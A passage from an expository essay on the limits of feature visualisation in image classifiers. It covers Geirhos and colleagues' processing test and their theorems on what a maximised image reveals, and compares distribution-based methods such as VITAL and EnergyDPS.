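An ordinary change of dataset can't explain why the synthetic images failed. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other collections of photographs, ImageNet-V2, which differs slightly from ImageNet, and NINCO, which contains none of ImageNet's classes. In nearly all layers, photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more similar to each other than the visualisations were to ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the visualisations could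 still be further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

The result is clear for this method and network, but its interpretation is open to doubt. The correlation is computed over all the values in a layer, so it depends on where channels are active as well as which ones are. If photographs usually show one cat near the middle and the visualisation shows many cat fragments, the correlation will be low even if the same channels are active. Averaging each channel over its positions first would show how much of the difference comes from layout. The scale is also unreliable where $\rho_{\text{same}}$ and $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ are close, because it divides by their difference. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where this difference was below 0.01.

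The test can also fail an image that correctly shows what the network uses. A picture of the watermark alone shows exactly what the horse classifier uses, but it would probably fail because it lacks the horse, grass and sky that activate many other units in every horse photograph. VITAL's horse would probably pass. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge the opposite error with the example of a unit that responds to grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the test even though the unit ignores the cow. They therefore call passing the test a necessary but not sufficient condition for a reliable visualisation. The watermark example suggests that it isn't strictly necessary either, at least when a network relies on a single isolated cue.

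Even so, similarity near zero in the middle layers is a reason for caution. Olah and colleagues described these layers as responding to textures and parts of objects, so a good visualisation should produce at least some of the same activity in them as photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and the essay on tweaking gives the same advice.

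### What the maximum says about the rest of the function

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what anyone can infer from a maximised image. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that gives every image an activation between 0 and 1. An ideal visualisation gives the viewer the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values. The viewer then has to predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$.

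A viewer who ignores the two images and always guesses halfway between the lowest and highest activations will be wrong by at most half the range. The main theorem is that the images can't improve this guarantee. For any way of making predictions and any unit $f$, there is another unit with the same visualisation for which some prediction is wrong by at least half the range.

The proof needs only two simple functions. Let $x$ run from 0 to 1 and measure how horse-like an image is:

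$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\,2x-1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\,2x)$$

The first unit, $f_1$, stays at 0 until the image is half horse-like and then rises steadily. The second, $f_2$, rises from the start and reaches its maximum at the halfway point. Both can have the same visualisation, with the lowest activation at $x=0$ and the highest at $x=1$. (Each function has a flat stretch, so one of its extremes is not unique, but a very slight slope would make it unique.) At $x=0.5$, however, $f_1$ is 0 and $f_2$ is 1, so any single prediction of the activation there must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

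The theorem covers neural networks, functions made of straight pieces, and functions that only rise or only fall. By a second theorem, the viewer can't be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that the function is convex, meaning it never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, reduces the guaranteed error to a quarter of the range at best. Exact prediction is always possible for constant functions and for straight lines with a single input, but an image has many thousands of inputs.

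A known limit on how fast the activation can change also helps, if the limit is low enough. If the activation rises from 0 to 1 between two images and the limit barely allows this, the activation has to rise almost evenly between them. In ordinary classifiers, the activation can change sharply with tiny changes in the pixels, so the limit is probably too high. Adversarially robust networks come closer to having a low enough limit.

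These proofs make strong assumptions. They consider the worst case, where a single badly predicted image counts as a failure, even if it is noise that no camera would produce. They allow networks of any size. For trained networks, they require only that some training set, not necessarily one resembling ImageNet, would produce the function. They also assume that the viewer knows only the visualisation and the unit's type of function, whereas real viewers know what horses look like and expect similar images to produce similar activations. On the other hand, the theorem assumes a perfect search, but a real search finds only a nearby peak.

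People can predict activations from synthetic images somewhat better than chance, as the earlier prediction tests found. Geirhos and colleagues reply that this doesn't contradict the theorem. A viewer's guesses may work for one unit, but they would fail for another possible unit with the same visualisation, and the viewer can't tell in advance which of the two the network contains. Training may produce the more predictable kind far more often. Geirhos and colleagues leave this question open, because answering it would require knowing which functions training tends to produce. They add that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn in training.

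Geirhos and colleagues also looked for signs that simpler units are easier to interpret. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started the search from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. Units whose gradients turned less at the start tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between the turning angle and the score from an earlier human study. The distance of the whole search path from a straight line showed no relationship with interpretability. They call this evidence very preliminary.

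A person who controls a network can change its visualisations while leaving its behaviour on photographs almost unchanged. This matters most when that person has an incentive to mislead, so an outside auditor should not rely on the visualisations.

### Whether the objection reaches distribution-based methods

Geirhos and colleagues see two ways forward: making stronger assumptions about the network or abandoning activation maximisation. VITAL (2025) and EnergyDPS (2026) take the second. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend running their processing test on every new method, but Görgün and colleagues do not report running it on VITAL, and the main text of the EnergyDPS paper contains no results from it.

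VITAL would probably do well on the test because it matches the activations of photographs in five parts of the network. A pass would therefore mean little, although it isn't guaranteed, since VITAL ignores the positions that the test compares. EnergyDPS would probably also do well, but so would an unguided sample from its diffusion model that happened to show the right object. Ordinary photographs pass by definition, as Geirhos and colleagues point out. A better test for these methods is to remove something from the image and see whether the activation falls.

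Geirhos and colleagues say the theoretical objection extends to dataset examples, because two units can have the same top five or ten photographs and still behave very differently on others. The same reasoning applies to VITAL's 50 references.

The tilted distribution behind EnergyDPS is different, at least in principle. Rearranging its definition gives

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\log\frac{q_\beta(x)}{p(x)} + \log Z(\beta)\Big]$$

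Anyone who knew both distributions exactly could therefore calculate the unit's score, up to a constant, for every image that $p$ allows. A single maximum doesn't contain this information. But a user sees only a few samples, such as the four per feature in Zhou and colleagues' rating study, and many functions could have produced them.

Samples at several levels of activation can still rule out some of these functions. The two units in the proof have the same maximum, but an activation of 0.5 occurs at $x=0.75$ for the first and $x=0.25$ for the second. Samples at that level would look fairly horse-like for the first unit and barely horse-like for the second.
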